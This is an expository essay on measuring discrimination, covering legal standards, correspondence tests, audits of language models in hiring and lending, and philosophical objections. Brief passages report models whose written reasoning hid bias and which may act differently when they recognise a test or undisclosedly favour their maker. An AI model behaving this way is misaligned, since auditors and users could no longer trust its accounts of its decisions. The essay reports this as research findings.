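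Criado and colleagues set x at 0.8, following the American four-fifths rule of 1978, and reported only statistically significant differences. They treated an input as revealing a protected characteristic if the association between them exceeded 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the census data, 11 percent of women and 30 percent of men had an income above $50,000. Since 11 is less than 0.8 × 30, the algorithm reported a violation. It also reported that foreign workers in a German credit dataset were less likely to be rated good risks, and that African American defendants were less likely to get a low risk score from COMPAS.

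These are differences in raw outcomes, so they don't show that anyone treated equally qualified people differently. Using raw outcomes is also an advantage over the discrimination function, d(x), because the norm on indirect discrimination would capture the disparity caused by a diploma requirement like Duke Power's, which d(x) misses.

The norm uses a ratio and covers every outcome, so the same decisions can satisfy it for one outcome and violate it for another. Suppose a bank approves 98 percent of White applicants and 92 percent of Black applicants. The ratio of approval rates is 0.94, which passes. But the bank refuses White applicants only a quarter as often as Black applicants, which violates the norm. In the census data, the algorithm similarly reported a violation because an unusually small share of married people were classed as having a low income.

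The algorithm also classifies direct discrimination as "inconsequential" if the outcomes stay within the four-fifths ratio, although the law makes no such allowance for direct discrimination. If a hiring program used race as an input and selected 25 percent of White and 23 percent of Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.92 and the violation would be classified as inconsequential. Criado and colleagues still recommend examining such cases as possible signs of bad practice.

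A network that estimates discrimination has to compare groups, which would break the first norm. It would need an explicit exception to use the protected characteristic.

### European rules on sensitive data

EU data protection law similarly prohibits organisations from processing special categories of data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, except under narrow exceptions. Sex and age are not special categories, so researchers can study gaps by sex under the ordinary rules.

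The EU's AI Act originally allowed only the providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, to use this data to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the permission to deployers, the organisations that use such systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. According to its preamble, bias can also arise from what deployers do, or in systems outside the high-risk group, such as some tools for assessing permit applications. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

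The new provision is Article 4a. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* sets out, anyone who relies on it must meet all of its conditions, several of which would constrain a network trained on hiring records:

| Condition | Likely effect on the network |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job | The company may have to try fictitious applications first |
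| Technical limits on reuse, strong security and controlled access | Staff can't freely reuse applicants' ethnicity for other models |
| No other party receives or accesses the data | Companies can't pool applicants' ethnicity to train a joint network |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever is earlier | Outside researchers can't rerun the analysis later |
| Records explain why the processing was strictly necessary | The company has to justify each use in writing |

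Rules like García-Camino's could enforce several of these conditions, for instance by deleting ethnicity from the shared state once the company has corrected the bias. Deleting it there would not remove what the network had already learned from the data and stored in its weights.

The final agreement restored the "strict necessity" standard after the European Commission had proposed a looser test, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Article 4a does not require deployers, or providers of systems that aren't high-risk, to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems must do so, but for hiring and many other uses this duty now starts on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

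Article 4a was written to address bias in AI systems, so it probably does not cover a company that wants to use applicants' ethnicity to study how its human recruiters behave. Correspondence tests largely avoid the problem because an invented applicant has no personal data to protect. But the people who reply are real, and a prediction that a particular landlord discriminates would be personal data about that landlord.

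The amended AI Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The exemption also means that university researchers can't rely on Article 4a, so they need another legal basis for using sensitive data. If an equality agency later used their network to choose which employers to inspect, research would no longer be its sole purpose.

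The general rules on data may also change. On 21 October 2026, the EU's member states agreed their position on a separate reform, not yet law, that would make more personal data available for training AI (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ["More AI training, less data protection"]).

### American rules on statistical evidence

In the United States, the dispute is mainly about what a statistical disparity proves. The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 ties liability for unequal effects to likely intent. It guides the federal government but does not bind the courts, so private plaintiffs can still bring claims based on effects alone.

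In a private lawsuit, an employer whose diploma requirement halved one group's hiring rate could still have to show that the diploma matters for the job. Federal officials following the opinion would want further evidence that the requirement hid an intent to exclude. An employer that contacts 25 percent of White applicants and 23 percent of equally qualified Black applicants passes the four-fifths rule. But with enough applications, that gap is evidence of disparate treatment, which remains unlawful under the opinion.

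The federal change therefore makes correspondence tests more useful to enforcement agencies, relative to audits of raw hiring rates. It increases the usefulness of a network's predictions about untested employers less, because those predictions are based on how other employers behaved. That behavior might justify sending test applications to a company, but it is weak evidence of that company's intentions.

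Correcting a gap between groups also carries legal risk. If an American employer found that its software favoured White applicants and responded by setting a lower passing score for Black applicants, a rejected White applicant could sue for disparate treatment. Removing an input unrelated to the job and using the revised software for everyone would be easier to defend.

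## Applying the same tests to AI systems that make decisions

A recruiter who receives the same application under two names will notice, so researchers have to average over many applications. Hiring software usually treats each request as new, so a researcher can submit the same application under the names Emily and Lakisha and compare the answers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's screening software. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

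If a program always gives the same answer to the same input, two requests, one under each name, give the exact value of the discrimination function d(x) for that application, which is 1, 0 or −1. Other programs vary their answers at random. If one accepts an application 12 percent of the time under a White name and 10 percent under a Black name, estimating that gap with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 7,800 requests under each name. Two requests are enough if the program also outputs its probability of acceptance. Either way, researchers get a nearly exact label for each case, which no test of human employers can supply. They can train a network on those labels and check its estimates directly on new cases.

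Researchers can make fewer requests by choosing each one based on the earlier answers. In a test on short biographies, the method in *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) needed about 350 requests to estimate a fairness measure to within 0.02, compared with 1,748 for a stratified sample.

The label still applies only to the two names compared. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that changing only the name on a résumé moved a language model's scores in no consistent direction. Researchers therefore need many names for each group so that the effects of individual names average out. But the average gap between groups can then be zero even when the program treats individuals arbitrarily.

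### Auditing a language model

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. To audit one that screens résumés, researchers write a prompt containing the instructions, the job advertisement and the résumé, and ask for a yes or no. They send copies that differ only in the applicant's name or in a line stating race or sex. The model calculates a probability for every possible next word, so researchers can read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Some companies don't disclose these probabilities. Models that write out their reasoning first may also reach different answers on different runs, and researchers then have to repeat the request and count how often each answer appears.

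Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an early version of this procedure. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no questions about fictional people, on matters such as loans, job offers and parole. A yes always favoured the person. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which made 9,450 versions. In a second set, only names indicated race and gender. For each version they calculated

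p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

y = log(p / (1 − p))

and fitted the model

y = Xβ + Zu + ε

X contains the person's age, gender and race, and β gives the average effect of each. Z contains the question the model was answering, alone and in combination with those characteristics, so u allows the effect of race to be larger in visa questions than in loan questions. ε is the remaining error. Tamkin and colleagues call each value in β a discrimination score, which is zero if the model treats a group like the baseline, a 60-year-old white man.

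A discrimination score must be converted to get d(x). A score of 0.5 raises a 60 percent chance of a yes to 71 percent, but a 95 percent chance only to 97 percent. If the company's software always chooses the more probable answer, neither change affects the decision, but a shift from 49.9 to 50.1 percent would reverse it.

Claude 2.0 was more likely to answer yes for women, non-binary people and every non-white group than for white men, and less likely for people over 60. The racial effects were smaller when only names indicated race, and the effect for Black names was not statistically significant. Adding a paragraph that told the model to answer as if it had seen a profile without protected characteristics cut the average score to about 0.15. The new answers still correlated with the old ones at about 0.92, so the paragraph had not made every answer the same.

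### Audits of newer models

Gao and colleagues modelled their audit on Kline and colleagues' experiment with large employers. For each of 6,006 real job advertisements, they wrote four pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name, and asked 14 models whether to advance each applicant. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, advanced only the White applicant in 953 of the 24,024 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, but only one of the 14 models predates 2024.

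The size of a gap can depend heavily on the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, not to discriminate. With short, generic prompts, the models showed little bias. When the prompts included details such as a real company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave neutral justifications and did not reveal the bias.

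Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model itself. They averaged its activations (the numbers passed between its layers) for inputs about each group, and took the difference between the averages as a direction associated with race or sex. While the model ran, they set the activations' position along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting they tried.

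*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) audited two much newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, using 572 résumés from 11 occupations. Each model judged how well a résumé fitted a job on seven criteria, and a formula combined these judgments into a score out of 100. Stating a candidate's gender, ethnicity or origin, or implying it through a name, did not significantly change the average score or rank. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) also cites a study of 30,384 evaluations in which the effects of gender and race were close to zero.

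The models in Ul Haq and colleagues' audit were inconsistent, however. The researchers ran the same résumés seven times and compared each run's top five candidates with the five that scored best on average. About 30 percent of GPT-6 Luna's shortlist and 18 percent of GPT-6.1 Sol's changed from run to run. The researchers warn that such instability can hide bias, but the warning applies more to shortlists than to average scores. GPT-6 Luna's score for a given résumé typically varied by about four points between runs, but over 572 résumés, assuming one run per version, this noise adds an error of only about a quarter of a point to the average gap.

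Other audits found gaps in the opposite direction. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five mostly older models on 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions. All five estimated salaries 1.0 to 2.8 percent higher for the male versions. But the versions also differed in wording, with words such as "decisive" in the male ones and "empathetic" in the female ones. Where name, title and pronouns had a detectable separate effect, they accounted for a third to three-fifths of the gap. Salary estimates also differ from interview decisions, because a model could recommend women more often and still predict, perhaps correctly, that employers pay them less.

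The wording of the job advertisement also matters. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) found that stereotypically masculine ("agentic") wording lowered women's scores in the six models tested, and that coded exclusionary language lowered the scores of non-White candidates. An audit that uses only neutral advertisements would miss both effects.

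### An audit of mortgage decisions

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) started from 8,373 real American mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They made a second version of each by replacing the neighbourhood's figures with those of a mostly White neighbourhood that had a similar relative income and was in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances stayed the same, and the prompt never mentioned the applicant's race. Four small open models approved or denied each version.

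Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood versions more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7 percent of the original applications and 34.0 percent of the altered ones. Llama's average gap across states and groups was 12.0 percentage points. Telling it to ignore the neighbourhood cut this to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised it to 14.1. A general instruction to obey the law against lending discrimination increased another model's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points.

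The fourth model, Mistral-7B, denied both versions at nearly the same rate but gave different reasons. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it cited "other" as the reason for 51 percent of the originals and 8 percent of the altered versions. Applicants can do little with "other" as a reason. A network trained only on approvals and denials would detect almost no discrimination by this model.

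Real lenders had already denied every application in the sample, so the gaps may differ for stronger applicants. The prompts also left out credit scores, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. The study measures something close to redlining, and its results should not go into the same training set as gaps caused by an applicant's name.

### Searching for the worst cases

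Average gaps can miss small groups and unusual applicants, so computer scientists have developed programs that search for them. *TESTSGD* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that combines simple conditions on sensitive features to define groups, discards groups that are too small, and compares a network's predictions inside and outside each remaining group. One network was 60.7 percentage points more likely to predict high violent crime for communities that were less than 80 percent White and where more than 40 percent of women were divorced. But those communities may also differ from others in income or other features the network uses, so the disparity may not equal d(x), which requires everything else to stay the same.

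*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that tries every combination of protected characteristics for one person, holds everything else the same, and counts how many distinct results the network gives. It divides the scale from 0 to 1 into 20 equal bands and treats scores in the same band as one cluster. Suppose an applicant scores 0.31, 0.33, 0.52, 0.54, 0.71 or 0.72, depending only on race and sex. These scores form three clusters, but comparing only 0.31 with 0.33 would suggest that the network was fair.

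The search has two stages. First, the program writes two copies of the network as a set of equations, gives both copies the same unprotected features, and uses a solver to look for the largest difference between their scores. If the solver proves that the difference cannot exceed 0.05, the network passes. If it finds a person with a larger difference, the second stage starts from that person and searches randomly for people with more clusters. This search sometimes accepts a person with fewer clusters so that it doesn't get stuck.

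Akash and colleagues tested 20 small networks that predicted either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or whether a bank customer would subscribe to a service. The largest number of clusters ranged from 17 to 20 in the income networks and from six to nine in the bank networks where they ran the full search. In one income network, the program found an average of 2,245 people whose score depended on protected characteristics, but only about four of them had the maximum of 19 clusters. Such a person's scores fall in 19 of the 20 bands, so they must span at least 0.85.

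The full search left out two bank networks because the solver had certified them as fair. But an older program in the same comparison found violations in both, which casts doubt on those certificates.

The number of clusters also doesn't reliably show how severe the discrimination is. An applicant who scores 0.10 as a man and 0.90 as a woman has only two clusters. Another whose scores run from 0.34 to 0.51 can have five, even though they differ by at most 0.17. Keeping all of a person's scores, which together form a discrimination profile, is better for estimating discrimination.

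Correcting the networks was difficult. Akash and colleagues retrained 18 of them on the cases they had found, which usually reduced accuracy only slightly. The maximum number of clusters decreased in four networks, stayed the same in eight and increased in six. Rules for withholding the network's answer in the most sensitive regions worked better, but someone else then has to decide those cases.

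These networks had at most 318 neurons. Language models are far too large for the same kind of proof, but they can still be tested with a random search, which uses only their answers.

### What is still hard to measure

Changing one characteristic can create an impossible person, such as a married woman described as a husband. Akash and colleagues had to add rules to their program to prevent this. Audits of language models involve a similar trade-off. Real applicants reveal their background through affiliations, languages and wording as well as names. Adding those details makes a résumé more realistic, but it also makes it harder to tell which detail caused a difference in how the model treats applicants.

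A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, and its written reasoning may not reveal this. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences, such as favouring the company that made them, biased their answers, often without the models disclosing it. The experiments did not cover race or sex, but they suggest that auditors should not rely on a model's own account of how it reached an answer. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) tests for "performative compliance" by comparing models' responses when a group is named directly and when it is hidden in a puzzle. A company auditing its own software could instead insert altered copies of real applications into its normal workflow, using the same prompt as for all other applications.

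Estimates also go out of date when a company changes its model. Gao and colleagues measured a racial gap of +2.12 points for GPT-3.5, −0.61 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.14 for GPT-5.4-mini, where a positive number favours White names. An employer that switched between these models would change its gap without changing its hiring policy. A network trained on audits therefore needs the model version and the full prompt in x, and someone has to repeat the audit after each change.

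Finally, a person often acts on the software's output and can narrow or widen the gap between groups. Suppose a program recommends 30 percent of White applicants and 28 percent of equally qualified Black applicants. If a recruiter interviews half of the recommended applicants and 5 percent of the rest, the gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.9. If she instead interviews only 45 percent of the recommended Black applicants, it grows to 2.3 points. Neither Tamkin and colleagues nor Agarwal and colleagues tested this stage, though the former warn that people tend to defer to automated advice, so having a person make the final decision is not a sufficient safeguard. Measuring the combined effect requires an experiment with recruiters.

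### Why a model's gap is not society's

GPT-3.5's gap of 2.1 points happens to equal the average gap that Kline and colleagues found among large American employers, but this does not show that a model's gap measures society's. Later models have negative gaps, which favour Black applicants, and nothing in the experiments on employers suggests that employers have begun to do the same.

Language models learn from text, which is not a representative sample of hiring decisions. In post-training, developers train them further on examples and ratings of good answers. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared ten pairs of models before and after this stage. The models had to choose between two candidates whose résumés stated their sex, race and disability status. Post-training made the advantages of women and Black candidates about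 five times as large and the disadvantage of disabled candidates two and a half times as large.

Part of that change came from the models becoming more responsive in general. They had largely ignored qualifications before post-training, and afterward they gave qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as much weight. Relative to that weight, the advantages of women and Black candidates grew only moderately, and the disability penalty shrank.

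The researchers also compared 20 models after post-training with a meta-analysis of correspondence tests on human employers:

| Candidates compared | Human employers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Black with White | 32% fewer positive responses | Chosen 9% more often |
| Disabled with non-disabled | 41% fewer | 6% less often |
| Women with men | 4% more | 13% more often |

The effect sizes are not strictly comparable, because an employer can call both applicants or neither, while the models had to choose one. When two applicants are equally qualified, being chosen "13 percent more often" means being chosen about 53 percent of the time. The difference in format less easily explains why the effects for race differ in direction.

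A model's gap can become part of society's if enough employers use the model. Human employers differ widely, so an applicant rejected by one may do well with another, but if many employers use the same software, it may reject the same person at all of them. Estimating that effect requires data on which employers use which model and how closely they follow it.

A network that estimates discrimination should keep separate outputs for human employers and for software. It could use a language model's gap between groups as one input when estimating an employer's gap, but only after correspondence tests had shown that employers' gaps tend to be larger where the model's gap is larger.

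## Whether discrimination is a quantity that a test can measure

A researcher who submits the same application to hiring software under the names Emily and Lakisha can measure exactly how much the software's output differs. Some philosophers and legal scholars would still deny that this difference measures racial discrimination. They have four main reasons: race may not be something an experimenter can change on its own, a test of one decision leaves out earlier ones, accepted measures of fairness contradict each other, and two differences of the same size may not be equally wrong.

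### Changing race alone

Social scientists often define discrimination as the effect of race, meaning the difference in how an employer would treat someone if only that person's race were different. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this definition misunderstands what race is. The argument runs as follows:

1. To measure the effect of race, a researcher has to compare two cases that differ in race and in nothing else that matters.
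2. Race is a social position that slavery, segregation and unequal schooling created, and it shapes how people interpret everything else about a person.
3. Changing an applicant's race therefore changes the meaning of the rest of the application.
4. So no two applicants differ in race alone, and there is no separate effect to measure.

Statisticians who hold that there is "no causation without manipulation" question whether race can be treated as a cause. Nobody can turn a 23-year-old Black man into a White one and leave his schooling, neighbourhood and earnings as they were, because his race influenced all of them. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, proposed studying the decision-maker's perception of race instead. A correspondence test takes this approach by changing only the name that an employer reads.

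Kohler-Hausmann replies that this only shifts the problem to what the employer assumes. If both résumés list a high school diploma, the employer may assume that the Black applicant went to a worse school, because American cities long neglected schools in Black neighbourhoods. Listing the same mostly White school on both résumés would instead make the Black applicant unusual.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) point out in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* that criminal records raise the same difficulty. Suppose police make an arrest for one in ten offences by Black residents and one in twenty by White residents. One past arrest then implies about ten offences by a Black resident and twenty by a White one, so a prosecutor who knows this will not regard the two records as equal. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite research in which prosecutors charged White people arrested for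 minor offences more often than Black people with the same charges and number of past arrests. That could be discrimination against White people or a correction for discriminatory policing, and the charging data alone can't show which.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, answer the objection by dividing race into elements such as name, skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood, some of which an experimenter can change separately. Wasow and Sen (2025), in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, use surnames as an example. About 90 percent of people named Washington are Black, compared with 75 percent of those named Jefferson and 0.1 percent of those named Yoder. They also cite research in which skin tone explained more economic variation than ethnic category in Haiti, while ethnic category mattered more in Guatemala. They call their approach a partial solution.

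Kohler-Hausmann doubts that the elements work independently. If a name has its effect because of everything else that goes with being Black in America, changing those things would change the name's effect. This is a good reason not to expect a network trained on names to predict how employers respond to faces or accents, or how they will respond to the same names in thirty years.

A correspondence test estimates the difference in replies to randomly assigned names, and that difference exists whether race is a bundle of attributes, a social position or something else. *Causal Agnosticism About Race* recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, because the conditions for inferring causes often fail for race. A researcher could accept that advice and still report the difference in replies.

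The objection defeats the claim that a contact gap is the effect of race alone. It leaves the narrower claim that employers respond differently to these names on these résumés. To call that response discrimination, a researcher also needs the premise that employers ought to treat these applicants alike. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend that premise, but they do not reject such tests or most of the conclusions people have drawn from them.

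Most people would grant the premise for Emily and Lakisha. A harder example, also from Kohler-Hausmann, is a man and a woman with identical résumés who apply for jobs wearing identical skirts, and employers prefer the woman. The experiment varies only the applicant's sex, but whether the result shows sex discrimination depends on what employers may fairly expect men to wear.

### When the present gap is zero

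The sociologists Mario Small and Devah Pager have criticised economists for looking only at individuals who decide to treat groups differently. As Onuchic recounts, they argue that an organisation's rules, or people simply following the law, can also discriminate. This leads to an objection to correspondence tests. Earlier discrimination affects the qualifications people can show, but a correspondence test gives both applicants the same qualifications, so it removes any disadvantage that reaches them through their qualifications.

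Suppose equally able Black and White students apply for summer jobs and later for permanent ones. The summer employer favours White students. The permanent employer ignores race but prefers applicants with experience.

| | White students | Black students |
|---|---|---|
| Get the summer job | 60% | 40% |
| Callback rate for the permanent job, with experience | 30% | 30% |
| Callback rate for the permanent job, without experience | 10% | 10% |
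| Overall callback rate for the permanent job | 22% | 18% |

A correspondence test of the permanent employer would show no racial gap, because applicants with the same experience have the same chance of a callback. But Black students' overall callback rate is four points lower than that of equally able White students.

Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, call such a difference between equally qualified people total discrimination. They split it into direct discrimination, which is a response to the group itself, and systemic discrimination, which reaches the decision through other features. Write a(g, s) for the callback rate of people in group g with features s, and q for the qualification that makes people count as equal. Then one way to split the total is

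total = Σ P(s | White, q) × [a(White, s) − a(Black, s)] + Σ [P(s | White, q) − P(s | Black, q)] × a(Black, s)

where each Σ adds up the results for all possible features. The first sum is the direct part, an average of the discrimination function d(x). The second is the systemic part. In the example the direct part is zero, and the systemic part is 0.2 × 30 − 0.2 × 10, or four points.

Now suppose the permanent employer also calls back only 5 percent of Black applicants without experience. The total rises to seven points, of which two are direct and five systemic. This split averages the direct gap over White students' levels of experience. Black students more often lack experience, and averaging over their levels instead makes the direct part three points and the systemic part four. The total is the same either way, so researchers can't tell from the data which split is right. They choose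 between them, perhaps without noticing, when they decide how much experience to put on the résumés in a correspondence test.

Bohren and colleagues measured both parts by asking real hiring managers to rate how likely they would be to hire applicants for entry-level jobs. The managers saw three sets of résumés:

| Set | Names | Entry-level work experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | White | Typical of White applicants |
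| B | Black | Typical of White applicants |
| C | Black | Typical of Black applicants, given past discrimination |

The researchers calculated the difference in experience from an earlier experiment by Pager, in which employers favoured White applicants for entry-level jobs. Managers rated set C about a fifth of a standard deviation below set A. The difference between A and B was small and statistically insignificant, so almost all of the disadvantage was systemic. The managers had been told about Pager's results and how the missing experience had arisen, but they still marked applicants down for it. This information may also have made them more careful about names, so the direct gap could be larger in ordinary hiring.

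One employer's discrimination can also lower a group's pay at another employer during the same period. In another of their experiments, two companies paid participants according to a noisy measure of effort, and one company paid members of one group less for the same effort. Participants who expected this worked less, so they also earned less from the other company, which treated both groups alike.

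Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) report two field experiments in the published version of *Systemic Discrimination*. In the first, employers discriminated more against inexperienced workers, which made it harder for those workers to get the experience that later employers valued highly. The second showed how differences in the language of recommendation letters for men and women can lead to systemic discrimination in science and technology hiring.

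Researchers could extend a network to cover some of this. In the students' original example, testing both employers would reveal the summer employer's 20-point gap and the permanent employer's 20-point preference for experience. Multiplying the two (0.2 × 0.2) gives the missing four points. But the researchers would also have to know which early jobs lead to which later ones, and the tests can't show this because fictitious applicants have no careers to follow.

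They would also have to choose q. Duke Power's diploma requirement was discriminatory if equally qualified workers are those who could do the job equally well, but not if they are those with the same diplomas. Bohren and colleagues leave this choice to the researcher but insist that the researcher state it.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would object even to separating the direct part from the rest, because they think a prosecutor's perception of race already includes beliefs that earlier discrimination produced. If they are right, we can still calculate a direct gap of two points, but it does not isolate what the present decision-maker added to an otherwise neutral situation.

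The objection rules out using the contact gap to measure all the discrimination that applicants face, but the gap can still estimate how one employer treats similar applications.

### When measures conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, the risk-scoring tool used in Broward County. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled 45 percent of the Black defendants and 23 percent of the White ones as high risk, according to Narayanan (2022), in *The limits of the quantitative approach to discrimination*, a lecture by a Princeton computer scientist. A gap like that looks like plain evidence of bias. But it can occur even if a label means exactly the same thing for both groups, as in this invented example with 1,000 people in each:

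| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 300 (30%) | 500 (50%) |
| Labelled high risk | 250, of whom 150 reoffend (60%) | 750, of whom 450 reoffend (60%) |
| Labelled low risk | 750, of whom 150 reoffend (20%) | 250, of whom 50 reoffend (20%) |
| Labelled high risk, among those who don't reoffend | 100 of 700 (14%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Labelled low risk, among those who do reoffend | 150 of 300 (50%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |

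The labels are calibrated, meaning that people with the same label reoffend at the same rate in both groups. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group B are over four times as likely to get the high-risk label as those in group A.

A better program could not in general satisfy both standards. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of high-risk labels that are correct, and m the share of reoffenders who are labelled low risk. The false alarm rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk label, is then

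false alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

For group A this gives 0.43 × 0.67 × 0.5, or 14 percent. If v and m are the same for both groups but p differs, the false alarm rates must differ unless every high-risk label is correct. In that case, low-risk labels can be equally accurate in both groups only if they are all correct too. So a program can be calibrated and have equal error rates only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

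If the program never receives a person's race, changing race alone can't change the label, so the discrimination function d(x) is zero. Race may still have influenced the label, since the program may use a postcode that reveals it. Hu (2022) argues in *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?* that distinguishing among the causal effects of race can't resolve such cases.

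A single score for how discriminatory the program is could therefore be a gap of zero or of 46 percentage points, depending on the measure. Averaging the measures would not help, because the result would depend on the weight given to each. Narayanan recalls that computer scientists spent years looking for one mathematical definition of fairness and failed.

The best reply is that the measures describe different things. A judge wants to know how often people with a given label reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of being mislabeled. Both can be calculated exactly, and they conflict only when someone requires both to be equal across groups. This conflict rules out an all-purpose discrimination score, but a researcher can still report a contact gap if it is described as only that.

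The same arithmetic applies to a network that flags employers for discrimination, with two industries in place of groups A and B. If the network's flags are equally reliable in both industries, it will wrongly flag 14 percent of the innocent employers in one and 60 percent of those in the other. An innocent employer in the second industry could complain, much as the defendants could, that it was judged by the conduct of other employers in its industry.

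### Equal gaps and unequal wrongs

Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a thick ethical concept because people who call something discrimination are usually condemning it as well as describing it. On this view, how wrong a difference in treatment is depends on the group's history, what is at stake and why the decision-maker treated people differently. A contact gap measures none of these things, so two gaps of the same size can differ greatly in how wrong they are.

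LinkedIn users accepted requests from White profiles about three percentage points more often than requests from Black profiles. Bail judges in New York released White defendants about four percentage points more often than Black defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be rearrested. The two gaps are nearly the same size, but being jailed harms a person far more than missing a contact on a website.

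Whether a gap counts as discrimination also depends on the group. An employer who disliked freckles could produce the same gap as one who disliked Black applicants, but Kohler-Hausmann argues that the first employer is merely irrational or mean, because freckles don't put people at a disadvantage throughout society.

Knowing that the gap concerns race is also not enough to show that the unequal treatment is wrong. Hinsch, in *Differences That Make a Difference*, argues that familiar lists of protected characteristics do not explain when such treatment is wrong. A director may cast a Black actor as Martin Luther King, and a police force may have good reason to choose officers from the main ethnic group in a neighbourhood. Hinsch thinks the question is whether a practice places unreasonable burdens on people, which depends on its purpose and context.

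One way to answer the objection is to separate the description from the condemnation. Dellunde, Pujol and Vitrià (2023), in *Cerrando una brecha* ("Bridging a gap"), recommend a definition by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen that does not assume discrimination is wrong. It requires all of the following:

- The discriminator believes that one person has a certain property and another does not.
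- The discriminator treats the first person worse.
- The belief is the reason for the worse treatment.
- The property is membership of a socially salient group, one that matters in many kinds of social interaction.
- Either many acts of this kind leave the group worse off, or would do so, or the discriminator acts from hostility or a belief that the group is inferior or should be kept apart.

Because the definition depends on what the discriminator believes, a man whose records wrongly list him as a woman can be a victim of discrimination against women. This suits correspondence tests, where the applicant's race is only what the employer believes it to be. A gap in replies that is too large to be chance is evidence that some employers meet the second and third conditions. The fourth and fifth depend on facts about society that can't be learned from the replies, so an experiment on freckles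 could find an equally large gap even though neither condition was met.

Dellunde and colleagues doubt that any single formal definition can capture the concept. But some aspects of wrongness may come in degrees. Hinsch argues that the procedural fairness of statistical profiling does, and proposes the general form of an index for it. A larger gap is also plausibly worse when everything else is equal. A regulator could therefore use predicted gaps to rank employers who hire for the same kind of job and have similar reasons for their decisions. Ranking an employer against a landlord or a judge would require comparing how bad it is to lose a job, a flat or one's freedom, and training a network on replies provides no basis for that comparison. The objection shows that a contact gap does not measure an amount of wrong, but the gap can still serve as one piece of evidence in a moral judgement.

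### Testing the validity of a predicted gap

Social scientists have a standard way of examining whether a number measures the concept it is supposed to measure, a property they call construct validity. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied this approach to fairness in computer systems in their 2021 paper *Measurement and Fairness*. They distinguish seven kinds of validity. Here is how a network's predicted contact gap for an employer might fare on each:

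| Kind of validity | What it requires | A predicted contact gap |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The number looks like a plausible measure | Good, since ignoring equally qualified Black applicants looks like discrimination |
| Content | It covers the whole concept, as people understand it | Poor, since it leaves out job offers, harassment at work and systemic discrimination |
| Convergent | It agrees with other measures of the same concept | Weak on present evidence |
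| Discriminant | It doesn't pick up a different concept | Uncertain, since names may also signal social class |
| Predictive | It predicts related outcomes | Requires evidence beyond replies to applications |
| Hypothesis | It supports well-founded theories about the concept | Some support, since gaps seem larger where hiring is more subjective |
| Consequential | Using it has acceptable effects | Depends on who uses it and how |

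The evidence on convergent validity is discouraging. Quillian and colleagues found that discrimination between interview and job offer was uncorrelated with discrimination at the callback stage. If both are forms of the same thing, a good measure of an employer's overall discrimination should reflect both. Human ratings could provide another comparison, but raters disagree so much that a low correlation would not show which measure is inaccurate.

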